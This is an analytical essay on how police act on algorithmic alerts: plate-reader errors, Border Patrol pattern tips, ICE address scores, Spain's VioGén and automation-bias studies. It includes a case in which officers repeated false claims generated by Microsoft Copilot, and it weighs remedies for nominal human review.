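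In 2022 Alek Schott drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, for a business meeting. He stayed overnight in a hotel about 80 miles from the border, met a colleague in the morning and went with her to the meeting. Federal agents knew about the hotel and the colleague. At the Border Patrol's request, deputies from Bexar County stopped him on his way home, held him beside the road for more than an hour and searched his car. They found nothing. Schott sued, and his case was still pending when the investigation appeared. Although the agents knew about his journey, it seems that nobody checked whether he was travelling for work. The deputies could have done so at the roadside in a few minutes by looking at a meeting invitation or calling the colleague.

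Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo drove for a small company that carries parcels from immigrant families in the United States to relatives in Mexico. In February 2025 a police officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped his pickup for driving 50 mph in a 45 mph zone. The Border Patrol had asked for the stop and said that the truck and its trailer could contain contraband. The officer used plate-reader data to question him about his route. Gutierrez Lugo agreed to a search, which turned up several thousand dollars in cash but no contraband. The officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering and organised crime.

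According to his supervisor, the driver's customers usually paid in cash, so he would have carried a lot of it on any run. Someone who already suspected smuggling must have seen the cash as confirmation, but it is strong evidence against a driver only if an innocent driver in the same job would be unlikely to have it. Calling the company and checking the parcel receipts might have settled this before the arrest. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually gave up trying to seize the money and the vehicle. The company's owner estimates he spent $20,000 on lawyers.

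### Eighty-five per cent, or one in ten

Two people who worked with these tips gave very different impressions of how often they succeed. A former Border Patrol agent in California told Tau and Burke that the programme found contraband 85% of the time once he learned which patterns looked suspicious. Joel Babb, the deputy who stopped Schott, said after the fruitless search that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". Schott's lawyers take this to mean that most of the department's searches find nothing.

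Whether the stops are worth making would depend on this difference. A programme that was right 85% of the time would be well above the 20% threshold from the earlier street-stop example, while one that was right 10% of the time would be below it.

But nobody measured either figure. The former agent gave a percentage without saying how many tips it was based on. He may have been remembering only the cars he chose himself, or only those that deputies searched, and people remember finding drugs better than finding nothing. He also had a reason to think well of his own work. Babb was speaking at the roadside and may have meant searches of every kind, including those unrelated to the Border Patrol. "Nine times out of ten" is also a common way to say "usually". Both men could be right about their own experience, because they worked in different states and probably counted different things. A former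 official from another sector said he knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone.

To measure the success rate, an agency would have to log each tip when sending it, before anyone knows the outcome. The log would need to show whether police located, stopped and searched the car, and what they found. The count would have to include tips that nobody followed up. The agency would also need a comparison group, such as cars the same deputies searched after ordinary traffic stops. If deputies found contraband in one in ten of those as well, the tips would be no better than ordinary stops at leading them to contraband.

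Private companies now sell similar tools to local police, with no better evidence of accuracy. Stanley reports that Flock's "Multi-State Insights" alerts police when a suspect vehicle appears in several states, and its "Convoy Search" finds vehicles that often travel together. Outsiders don't know the tools' logic or error rates. Stanley asks whether any movement pattern can pick out criminals without also flagging far more innocent people. Kansas City lies across a state line, so many people there appear in two states every working day. Two cars that always travel together may belong to a couple who work in the same office.

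### How a tip disappears from the record

Parallel construction means giving a separate, ordinary reason for a stop to hide the real source of the suspicion. The practice is older than these programmes. A 2013 Reuters investigation, cited by Gizmodo, found that a DEA unit had passed intelligence to ordinary police forces, some of it from the National Security Agency. The unit told agents to conceal where a case had come from and "recreate" the investigation by conventional means.

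A federal agent sends a deputy a description of a car on the highway. The deputy follows the car until the driver breaks a traffic rule, which seldom takes long because, as Babb said in his deposition, "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for". After the stop, the deputy asks the driver about the journey and tries to get consent for a search. Tau and Burke explain that police and agents call these "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stops, the last because they wall off the tip from the official reason for the stop.

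The paperwork matches the official reason. Babb testified that he typically writes "subsequent to prior knowledge" in his reports, which acknowledges a tip but reveals little about it. He deleted the group chat in which he and federal agents exchanged information, although Schott's lawyers recovered part of it. In another set of messages that Tau and Burke obtained, a member of the chat had turned on automatic deletion. Former officials said that the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details of its hidden cameras.

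This makes the usual review of a stop nearly useless as a check on the tip. A supervisor who reads Gutierrez Lugo's file can ask whether he was driving at 50 in a 45 zone. He may well have been, but that wouldn't show whether his route was a good reason to suspect him. A driver whom police release with a warning never learns of the tip, so he can't point out that it was wrong. And if deputies don't record that a search began with a tip and found nothing, the Border Patrol can't tell which patterns keep producing wrong tips.

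Jake Laperruque told 404 Media that the Border Patrol seemed to be using parallel construction in Olson's case. The roadside evidence supports him, since Beck gave the plate as the reason for the stop and did not mention the tip. But Beck later acknowledged the tip in writing, and Olson's defence received Phelps's document. This gave the defence material it could question, which Schott had to file a lawsuit to get.

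Supervisors and prosecutors should be able to see the tip behind a stop as well as the traffic offence, even if camera locations stay unpublished. The argument for secrecy, that smugglers would change their routes if they knew what the software looks for and where the cameras are, is a good reason only for withholding the locations from the public. Someone who has to approve such a stop can ask for the tip in writing, with the sender's name, the time and the facts behind it, and can require the officer's report to mention it. These checks do not settle whether a genuine traffic offence makes the stop lawful.

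### When a plate alert is wrong

Plate reads are the easiest of these records to check. A camera photographs a passing car, and software converts the plate to text and searches for it on a hot list of plates linked to stolen cars, wanted people and so on. If the software finds a match, officers receive an alert, usually with the photograph. The police and the camera company hold the image, and the agency that listed the plate holds the record behind the listing.

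The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists 279 incidents involving automated licence plate readers (ALPRs). Most concern misuse, such as officers tracking former partners. About three dozen are errors, and in 17 of those police drew guns. The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because the institute collects bad cases from news reports and public records and doesn't count correct alerts. The institute is also suing two cities over their cameras and represents Schott. The database still shows what goes wrong, and the errors it lists fall into three groups that call for different checks.

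**The software misreads the plate.** In Toledo, Ohio, in 2024, a camera misread a 7 as a 2. Officers held an innocent driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours. In Morristown, Tennessee, a camera misread the letter O as a zero, and police detained two grandparents at gunpoint while their three-year-old granddaughter watched. Dirt on the plate caused a misread in Atherton, California. A sheriff's office in South Carolina blamed another on a tinted plate cover, the same kind of obstruction Beck noted on Olson's car.

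**The hot list is wrong.** The software reads the plate correctly, but the plate should not be on the list. In Hercules, California, and Greenville, South Carolina, police recovered stolen rental cars but did not update the list, so officers later detained the next people to drive them. In other cases someone entered the wrong plate number. Police in Colorado repeatedly pulled over three innocent drivers because of this kind of mistake. Even if an officer realises the mistake at the roadside, police can stop the driver again until someone corrects the list.

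**Police have the wrong vehicle or the wrong person.** The plate read may be correct, and the hot list may not be involved. Detectives search the camera records for a car that was at a crime and settle on one that resembles it. In Port Canaveral, Florida, police arrested Maurice Walters because a camera had misidentified his car as one from an earlier chase, and he spent 12 days in jail. Ladavius McNair, a doctoral student in Atlanta, spent 30 days in jail over a road-rage shooting. In Redmond, Washington, officers detained a suspect's innocent father after the data linked him to the suspect's vehicle.

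The longest detentions in the database come from this last group. Anyone who looks at the plate can spot a misread, so the driver is usually held for only minutes or hours, though these can be terrifying. When police have picked out the wrong car, rereading its plate only confirms that they have found the car they were looking for. It is more useful to check, as with a face match, what ties the car to the crime and where the driver was at the time. Amadeus Purcell of Reidsville, North Carolina, whom police accused of reckless driving, cleared himself with a Wendy's receipt he happened to have in his car.

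The database's closest figure to an error rate comes from Roseville, California. Over two years, Flock sent police there 1,427 alerts about stolen cars and cars used in felonies, and in 71% of them the camera had misread the plate. The software could have misread a much smaller share of all plates, because few passing cars are on a hot list and even rare misreads can outnumber correct alerts. Roseville's figure is several years old and other cities may do better, but police there could not sensibly have acted on an alert until someone had looked at the picture.

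### A gunpoint stop in Arkansas

In February 2026, officers in Sherwood, Arkansas, pulled over an innocent couple and ordered them out of their car at gunpoint because a Flock camera had misread one digit of their plate. *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by a lawyer whose organisation challenges such surveillance in court, describes what appears to be the same stop. According to the article, the alert was for a stolen vehicle, and the couple had a small baby with them.

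There were several chances to catch the mistake before anyone drew a gun. Whoever received the alert could have compared the photograph with the number the software read from it. The officers following the car could have read its plate themselves and given a dispatcher that number instead of the one in the alert. The dispatcher would have found that nobody had reported the car stolen. If the stolen vehicle was a different make or colour, that would have been another warning. It is unclear whether anyone made any of these checks.

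The driver of a stolen car may be armed or try to escape, so officers are justified in calling for a second patrol car. Following at a distance until it arrives gives them more time to read the plate. In Roseville, an unchecked alert had at most a 29% chance of being right. An earlier example set the threshold for an armed entry at 80%. A gunpoint stop of a family car is not quite the same as an armed entry, but a mistake in either can kill someone.

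Before a stop, an officer can make four checks, usually without losing sight of the car:

1. **Plate.** Read every character on the car itself and compare it with the alert. Look twice at pairs that cameras confuse, such as O and 0. If dirt, a cover or darkness hides a character, the match is unconfirmed.
2. **State.** Two states can issue the same combination of characters, so the state on the plate has to match the one on the hot list. The type of plate has to match too. In Sedgwick County, Kansas, deputies held a couple at gunpoint after a camera failed to tell a temporary plate from a permanent one.
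3. **Vehicle.** Compare the make, model and colour with the description in the record. A stolen white van and a blue saloon with the same number usually mean that someone has misread or mistyped the plate, although thieves do also move plates from one car to another.
4. **Current record.** Ask the dispatcher to look up the plate again now, and have the agency that listed it confirm that the theft or warrant still stands. This would have caught the recovered rental cars.

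A car that passes all four is very probably the one on the list. The person driving it may still be the owner's father.

### Addresses and the confidence score

An address is only as reliable as the record it came from. The most common fault is that the record is out of date, which may also explain the yellow rating of the house in Fresno. Some people have their post sent to a relative's address, and a clerk can type flat 21 instead of flat 12.

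ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), ICE's Palantir tool, lets an officer open a dossier on a person by selecting them on a map. IBTimes UK reports that the dossier contains a photograph, date of birth, immigration file number and last known address, with an "Address Confidence Score" between 0 and 100. According to 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*, the score draws on data from the federal health department and other government agencies. Fortune (2026) reported that the sources include Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Neither Palantir nor the Department of Homeland Security answered Fortune's questions about how ICE uses the tool.

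An ICE officer identified in Oregon court papers only as JB testified that "the app could say 100%, and it's wrong", because the person might not live at the address, according to Techdirt's *ICE Officers Admit To Arrest Quotas During Court Testimony*. He called it a tool that "gives you probability". It is sensible to treat the score as a probability, but a probability is hard to act on without knowing where it comes from. The officer in the Oregon raid case mentioned earlier, who did not know what data ELITE's recommendation was based on, could not tell whether a high score came from a rent payment last month or a health insurance form three years ago.

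Like a face-match score, an address score can be treated as a probability only after someone checks it against past results. ICE could do this by recording what officers find at each visit. Until someone publishes such a comparison, a score of 90 means only that the software ranks an address above one with a score of 70. 404 Media reports that immigrant rights lawyers have sued for the contracts and training material behind the tool.

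The address score estimates where a person lives, so even a perfect score would not show whether ICE may deport them. The map shows people with an "immigration nexus", which another officer testified could mean any past contact with immigration officials. That would include naturalised American citizens. If the address is right nine times in ten, but only half the people on the map are deportable, a visit has a 45% chance of reaching a deportable person's home, even though the screen shows 90%. This assumes that address accuracy and deportability are unrelated. Officers will also meet other people who live at the address.

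According to Biometric Update, the judge in the Oregon case was concerned that ELITE's leads were unreliable and could include people who were in the country lawfully. Another agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. A target like that gives officers little reason to spend time checking an address when they can drive to the next one on the map.

The quickest check is to ask for the source and date of the latest record that puts the person at the address. If that record is more than a few months old, officers need something newer, such as a lease, a utility account or a car registered to the person and parked outside. They should also confirm the person's immigration status from the file, because the address score doesn't measure it. If nobody can produce the record behind the score, watching the address for a morning may be the only way to find out who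 lives there.

### Errors, checks and access

Access in this table means what an officer can normally see without asking another agency. It varies between forces.

| Record | Typical error | Quickest check | Does the acting officer normally have access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial flag | Lawful income resembles drug money | Ask the analyst who paid, how much and when | No, only the analyst can see the transactions |
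| Travel pattern | A work or family trip resembles a smuggling run | Ask the analyst for dates and places, then ask the driver for proof of the trip's purpose | Rarely to the plate reads, but the driver can often show receipts or messages |
| Plate read | The software confuses two characters | Read the plate on the car | Yes |
| Hot list entry | A recovered car is still listed, or someone entered the wrong number | Have the dispatcher look up the plate again and call the agency that listed it | Yes, through the dispatcher |
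| Car linked to a crime | A similar car, or the right car with a different driver | Compare the pictures for damage and other marks, and find out where the driver was | Partly, since detectives usually hold the footage |
| Address | The person has moved, or never lived there | Ask for the source and date of the latest record | Often only to the address and its score |

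## What the approving officer's review adds

An approving officer improves on the software only by rejecting false alerts more often than true ones. In the million-person example, the middle threshold produced 80 true alerts and about 5,000 false ones, a precision of 1.6%. Suppose a supervisor reviews them all, approves 90% of the true alerts and rejects 90% of the false ones. That leaves 72 true alerts and about 500 false ones, which raises precision to 12.6%. If a second supervisor approves 98% of true and false alerts alike, about 78 true alerts and 4,900 false ones remain, and precision is still 1.6%.

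| Review | True alerts approved | False alerts approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| Approves 98% of everything | 78 | 4,900 | 1.6% |
| Rejects half at random | 40 | 2,500 | 1.6% |
| Approves 90% of true alerts and 10% of false ones | 72 | 500 | 12.6% |
| Two reviewers of that quality, making unrelated mistakes | 65 | 50 | 56% |

If a supervisor rejects half of all alerts but chooses which ones no better than chance, she halves the number of threats caught and leaves precision unchanged, even though she looks strict.

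An approval is further evidence about an alert, and its likelihood ratio is the share of true alerts the reviewer approves divided by the share of false alerts she approves. For the first supervisor this is 90/10, or 9. For the second it is 98/98, or 1, so an approval doesn't change the odds that the alert is true. Nominal sign-off has a ratio at or near 1.

Even the first supervisor falls short of the 20% bar for a street stop. To reach it while approving 90% of the true alerts, she would have to reject about 94% of the false ones. To reach the 80% bar for an armed entry, she could approve only 18 of the 5,000 false alerts. She also can't recover the 20 threats the software missed, because they never reach her screen.

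The last row of the table gives the usual argument for a second signature, which holds only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If the second reviewer reads only the first one's summary, she will tend to approve the same false alerts, and precision will stay close to 12.6%.

### What people do with a machine's advice

In the classic experiment on automation bias, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a flight simulator. Half also had a computer that pointed out events and recommended responses. The students knew that the gauges were always right. Students with the computer noticed only 59% of the events it failed to point out, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events. When the computer's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time.

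Police can make both kinds of error, by relaxing when no flag comes up or by approving a stop despite a plate that doesn't match.

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked more than 500 online workers to estimate how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested again before trial. Workers who saw a risk score made better estimates than those who did not, but worse ones than the score alone. They couldn't tell when the score was wrong or when their own estimates were. The score also raised their estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white ones. In a later experiment with 2,140 people, Green and Chen found that showing participants a score made them give risk more weight relative to other considerations. A reviewer can therefore make a less accurate estimate than the score alone, and can give risk more weight in the decision without noticing.

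Those participants were not police officers. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested Dutch officers on a realistic mock system, varying whether its recommendation matched the officers' intuitive judgement and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their judgement, and the explanations had no effect on trust.

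This result is partly reassuring, because officers who disagree with a faulty recommendation may well reject it. But Selten and colleagues point out that it also means a fair system may not correct a biased officer. When the officer and the software make the same mistake, perhaps because both learned from the same arrest records, the approval adds nothing.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for this kind of bias in three experiments in the Netherlands, each with between 605 and 1,345 participants. In the first, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance and evidence that contradicted it. Those told that an algorithm had made the prediction deferred to it no more than those told that a human expert had. The second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more willing to accept a prediction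 of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence, and it appeared whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

The third experiment, on civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases. Alon‐Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the participants in the earlier experiments were not civil servants, so the change in participants could also explain the result. If the scandal was the reason, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal.

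These results and those from the flight simulator can both be true, because the studies made different comparisons. Skitka and colleagues compared people who had a computer's advice with people who had none, and the advice did harm when it was wrong. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared a computer's advice with a human's and found the two about equally persuasive. A first answer also swayed the face-matching volunteers described earlier, whatever its source. The tasks differed too, since the students were doing several things at once, whereas people in the Dutch studies read one case with the contrary evidence in front of them. A supervisor with a long queue of alerts is in a situation more like the students'.

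Studies disagree on whether explanations, the reasons that some systems display beside a score, increase trust. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested text, pictures and a mixture of the two on retired police officers and lay people using a predictive policing system. The mixture raised the retired officers' trust, whereas Selten and colleagues had found no effect on trust. But the extra trust did not lead to better decisions, which is a bad result for a police force because people feel surer about the same mistakes.

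Police can also err by ignoring good advice, as staff in Bristol largely did with their scores. Jorgensen and colleagues cite interviews with 40 Police Scotland practitioners who were averse to facial recognition and predictive risk assessment. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, define appropriate reliance as neither stubbornly rejecting recommendations nor complacently accepting them.

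### VioGén and the 95% figure

Since 2007, Spain has used software called VioGén to rate the danger to women who report violence by a partner. When a woman goes to the police, an officer fills in a form with questions such as whether the man used a weapon or has shown controlling behaviour. VioGén then rates the risk of further violence as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. The officer can overrule the rating. Morondo Taramundi describes VioGén as semi-automated.

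The rating largely decides what the police do next. reframe[Tech] explains that the officer chooses from the protective measures attached to each level, then meets the woman again and fills in a second form to see whether her situation has changed. These checks are more frequent at higher levels. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), women at higher levels received patrols near their homes, places in shelters and monitoring of the man's movements. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reported that police must guard a woman at the extreme level around the clock until the risk falls. An officer who raises a rating can therefore commit colleagues to a lot of work.

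Officers accept VioGén's rating about 95% of the time, and critics cite this as evidence that police have handed the decision to software. Press reports in 2024 and 2025 gave the figure as current, and officials confirmed it to the New York Times, but the BBC traces it to a 2014 study. Spain overhauled the system in January 2025, so the rate may be different now.

The rate also can't show whether officers are reviewing anything. Suppose VioGén gives the wrong level in 50 of every 1,000 cases. An officer who found and corrected only those 50 would accept 95% of ratings. So would an officer who changed 50 ratings at random, who would on average correct two or three wrong ones and make 47 or 48 right ones wrong. Telling the two officers apart requires checking whether the ratings they changed were wrong more often than the ratings they left alone. Later violence is an imperfect guide to whether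 a rating was wrong, because a woman whose rating goes up gets more protection, which should make violence less likely.

The figures on women with low ratings give more cause for worry. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, cites interior ministry figures that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. Current or former partners had killed at least 247 women after VioGén assessed them. In 55 of the 98 of these killings covered by a judicial review, the woman's rating was negligible or low. ABC News later put total deaths at 274.

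One of these women was Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated at low risk in Madrid in 2022. The police accepted the rating and she went home without further protection, according to the Times account quoted in Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024). The authorities held her husband overnight and released him the next day. Seven weeks later he stabbed her to death and killed himself. The officers had met her and heard her account, so they had evidence about the danger that did not depend on the software.

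The same figures also suggest that the ratings help distinguish more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones. About 85% of active cases in November 2024 had low ratings, but those ratings accounted for only 56% of the reviewed killings. The other 15% of cases accounted for 44%. Per case, a killing was therefore more than four times as likely at the higher levels, even though women at those levels received more protection. The comparison is rough because the killings happened over many years and the 98 cases may not be typical. An officer would therefore be wrong to ignore VioGén's rating or to treat "low" as "safe".

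Eticas, a group that audits algorithms, makes a broader complaint in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. It found that only one in seven women who asked the police for protection in 2021 received it, and argues that the formula gives too little weight to psychological violence. Among women whose partners killed them, those without children had systematically received lower scores than those with children. Eticas also says that only 3% of victims get a rating of medium or above. That is much lower than the 15% of active cases in 2024, though the two figures may count different groups of women. Only 35% of the women Eticas interviewed had been told their rating, so most of them could not have disputed it.

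AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that few police officers are trained in gender-based violence and that some rely blindly on the algorithm's result. Some victims' organisations reject low ratings altogether, because reporting a violent man to the police is dangerous in itself.

Defenders of VioGén compare it with what police would do without it. AlgorithmWatch found almost nobody who thought women would be safer if Spain switched it off. Chief Inspector Espejo told the BBC that its risk calculation is usually adequate. Juan José López-Ossorio, a professor who defends the system, accepts that it needs constant improvement but says that other institutions must improve too, because risk changes over time. These are good reasons to keep the software, but they don't show that the officers' reviews add anything to it, and the published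 figures aren't enough to tell whether they do.

### A false claim that several senior officers passed on

In October 2025, West Midlands Police recommended that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match against Aston Villa in Birmingham. The recommendation went to a safety advisory group, which the city council convenes to advise on events. A staff member had searched for information with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and senior officers repeated some of what it produced. The case did not involve a threat index.

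Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, listed eight inaccuracies in the force's written report. He was then the chief inspector of constabulary, who oversees inspections of police forces in England and Wales. Most of the errors concerned disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played Ajax. Five of the eight were easy to check:

| What the force wrote | What Cooke found |
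|---|---|
| Maccabi's most recent British match was against West Ham in November 2023 | The match never happened |
| Maccabi fans threw innocent members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group |
| The police response involved 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
| Several officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |
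| Fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official Dutch reports mention one assault on one driver |

Some of these came from Copilot, including the West Ham match. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a parliamentary report by the Home Affairs Committee, found that some of the main claims about Amsterdam did too. Others had different sources. The 5,000 figure, for example, may have come from a remark by the Dutch about policing in Paris.

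The claim about the river is the easiest to trace. On 10 October the gold commander, who was in overall charge, put it in a letter to the chair of the safety advisory group. On 24 October the silver commander, who was responsible for the plan, repeated it in the written report, which the most senior level of the force approved. On 1 December the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs he had no concern about the force's account of what the Dutch police had said, although the Dutch had by then denied it. Each approval made the claim look better supported, but none of these senior people had added any evidence.

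Checking the report would not have required special access. The official Dutch reports contained the correct version, and the force had already assessed them. A search of West Ham's past results would have shown within a minute that the match was invented. The force also had an intelligence structure that was supposed to validate material, but some of the report never went through it. The intelligence commander had no part in preparing the report.

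Outsiders did not catch the errors either. The safety advisory group's chair asked for a clearer rationale but received the inaccurate letter of 10 October in reply. The Home Affairs Committee criticised the group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards. Cooke was more sympathetic to the group's members because he thought the force had argued so emphatically that they had little choice but to agree.

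The group decided on the ban on 16 October, eight days before the invented match first appeared in the report, so the match did not cause that decision. Cooke found that the oral briefing on 16 October did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies, though he thought the commanders would have had them in mind. The force also had genuine grounds to expect trouble, including intelligence that some local people planned to "arm themselves". But the group was meant to use the later report to reconsider the whole question, so the false claims could have affected whether the ban stayed.

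Guildford then repeated another unchecked claim about where the match had come from. He first told MPs it came from "social media scraping", and in January he said it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. Six days later he wrote to correct this. The committee accepted that nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence and that he had not meant to mislead it, but it criticised his lack of curiosity. In August 2026 the IOPC, which investigates police misconduct in England and Wales, announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The investigation concerns allegations, and the IOPC has not decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

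Both Cooke and the committee blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that supports what one already believes. The force had come to see Maccabi's fans as unusually dangerous, and Copilot's output supported that view. Selten and colleagues found something similar in Dutch officers.

### Why approvals become nominal

Reviewers fail for different reasons, and a remedy for one will often do nothing for another.

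Some approving officers cannot see the evidence behind a recommendation. Like the ICE officer in the Oregon case, they can only trust it or reject it outright, and neither improves precision.

Others can open the records but don't have time. At five minutes each, reviewing the 5,080 alerts in the million-person example would take one person about 423 hours, or 11 weeks of full-time work. A supervisor with one working day to review them all would have less than six seconds for each. One of the Bristol workers gave up checking a list of only 30 names.

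A reviewer may also lack the skill to judge what is on the screen, as the passport officers did. In Spain, an officer without training in domestic abuse may not recognise controlling behaviour as a warning sign, even after recording it on the form.

The fourth cause is blame. Suppose a supervisor thinks an alert has a 2% chance of being right. If she rejects it and it was right, she will have to explain to an inquiry why she ignored the software. If she approves it and it was wrong, officers apologise to a stranger and nobody mentions it to her. Approving is therefore better for her career however weak the alert is, so the officers learn nothing from her approval. With VioGén the same incentive works in the other direction, because an officer who accepts a low rating faces no consequences that day and can point to the score if something terrible happens. The logic is sound, but none of the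 experiments above measured how strongly this incentive affects police.

Sometimes an approving officer doesn't see a record because someone has decided to keep it secret from them. This can look like a lack of access, but the analyst could read the record aloud if allowed to. The Montana sergeant who stopped Kyle Olson may have been in this position. If so, better software would not have helped him.

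West Midlands does not fit neatly under any of these causes. Its commanders had the Dutch reports, two weeks between the letter and the written report, and long experience of policing football, but they had no reason to doubt a claim they already found convincing. This sixth cause is probably the hardest for an officer to notice in herself, because agreeing with a recommendation feels like judging it.

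### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who also ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't spot and correct a tool's mistakes, as the policies require. If oversight doesn't work, he argues, requiring it gives false reassurance and lets agencies adopt tools that the public would otherwise reject as too flawed. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the person who signed off.

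Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before an agency uses an algorithm for a decision, it should have to justify using one at all and show with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives should then be able to review the agency's case and, if they choose, reject it.

The best reply to his first claim comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault made the county's software show staff some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Staff did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and other records to compare the score with. So people can catch errors, at least when they have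 independent information, but many police approvals are made without it.

Other scholars reply that humans do more than correct mistakes. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists other roles, such as taking responsibility for a decision, slowing it down and treating the person affected with dignity. A woman reporting her husband may well want to speak to an officer even if the software would give the same answer. These are real benefits, but they leave precision at 1.6%. A force that defends an armed entry by saying a human approved it is claiming that the approval made a mistake less likely, and it should have to support that claim.

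If a force removed its reviewers and kept the software, police would act on any errors the reviewers now catch. Green argues that the force could also give up the software. That is often the better option for a tool that searches a million people for 100 threats. It is harder to recommend for VioGén, because Spanish police would still have to rank more than 100,000 active cases somehow.

Green seems right about who should bear the burden of proof, but his first claim is too general. The flight-simulator students and the hotline staff behaved very differently, so oversight working for one tool is no evidence that it works for another. A police force would have to show that oversight works for each kind of alert separately.

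### Which remedies have evidence behind them

| Cause | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Put the underlying record on the approval screen | Indirect: hotline staff with other information caught errors |
| No time | Cap the alerts per reviewer and raise the threshold if the queue exceeds it | None of the studies above tested it |
| No expertise | Send difficult judgements to specialists | Tested: trained facial examiners did better than passport officers |
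| Blame only for overriding | Hold reviewers responsible for accuracy, whichever way they decide | Tested on students, with fewer errors |
| Secrecy | Clear one reviewer to see the source, or refuse to act on it | None of the studies above tested it |
| The reviewer already agrees | Record the reviewer's own judgement before showing the score | Tested on lay people, with less over-reliance |

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability in a second flight-simulator experiment, reported in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students who were told they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. A force that judges supervisors on how quickly they clear the queue makes them accountable for speed instead.

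Some evidence also supports asking reviewers to decide before they see the score. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave 199 people advice from an AI system on choosing ingredients for healthier meals. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These groups followed wrong advice less often than people who received the advice with an explanation. They also disliked the designs that worked best, so a police force that adopts one should expect complaints and shortcuts. Deciding first can work only if the supervisor has other evidence to read, such as the call logs, before she sees a score of 84.

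Two popular remedies have worked less well. Displaying an explanation did not improve decisions in the 2025 experiment with retired officers. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt (2000) found that pairs in the flight simulator missed events and followed wrong advice as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss events. Students in a simulator are very different from police commanders, but the result for pairs fits what happened in the West Midlands.

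The inspectorate's full report on the West Midlands case, published in September 2026, recommends quality checks on any intelligence police produce with AI. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the inspectorate also wants new guidance telling members of safety advisory groups to declare their use of AI and to treat its output as always needing human verification. Declaring the source would have helped, because a commander who knew a claim came from Copilot might have looked it up. The instruction to verify is weaker unless it specifies who must check which record. West Midlands Police already had people whose job was to validate intelligence, but the force's report reached the safety advisory group without going through them.

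## What the law requires before police act on a score

An officer who authorises a tactical action on a score has to know whether there is a legal ground for the action, whether the software's output can supply that ground, and whether a human must check the output first. American courts have often ruled on legal grounds but hardly ever on human checks. The European Union has detailed rules on human checks but leaves the grounds for a stop to its member states, while Britain has rules on both.

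### Is there a legal ground?

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches and seizures, and courts apply two main standards under it. Reasonable suspicion allows a brief stop. The officer needs specific facts suggesting that this particular person is involved in a crime, and may pat the person down only with reason to think they are armed and dangerous. Probable cause, which means a fair probability of crime, allows an arrest or a search of a car for drugs. The Supreme Court has refused to express either standard as a percentage, so a judge won't approve a stop merely because the probability exceeds the 20% bar from the earlier example. Both standards also concern a particular crime, whereas many threat indices estimate only how dangerous someone is in general.

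The standards in England and Wales are similar. To search someone in the street, an officer normally needs reasonable grounds to suspect that the person is carrying something such as drugs, a weapon or stolen goods. An arrest requires reasonable grounds to suspect an offence and must also be necessary. However, the Road Traffic Act 1988 lets a uniformed officer stop any vehicle without suspicion. An officer can therefore stop a car on a number-plate alert alone but still needs grounds to search it.

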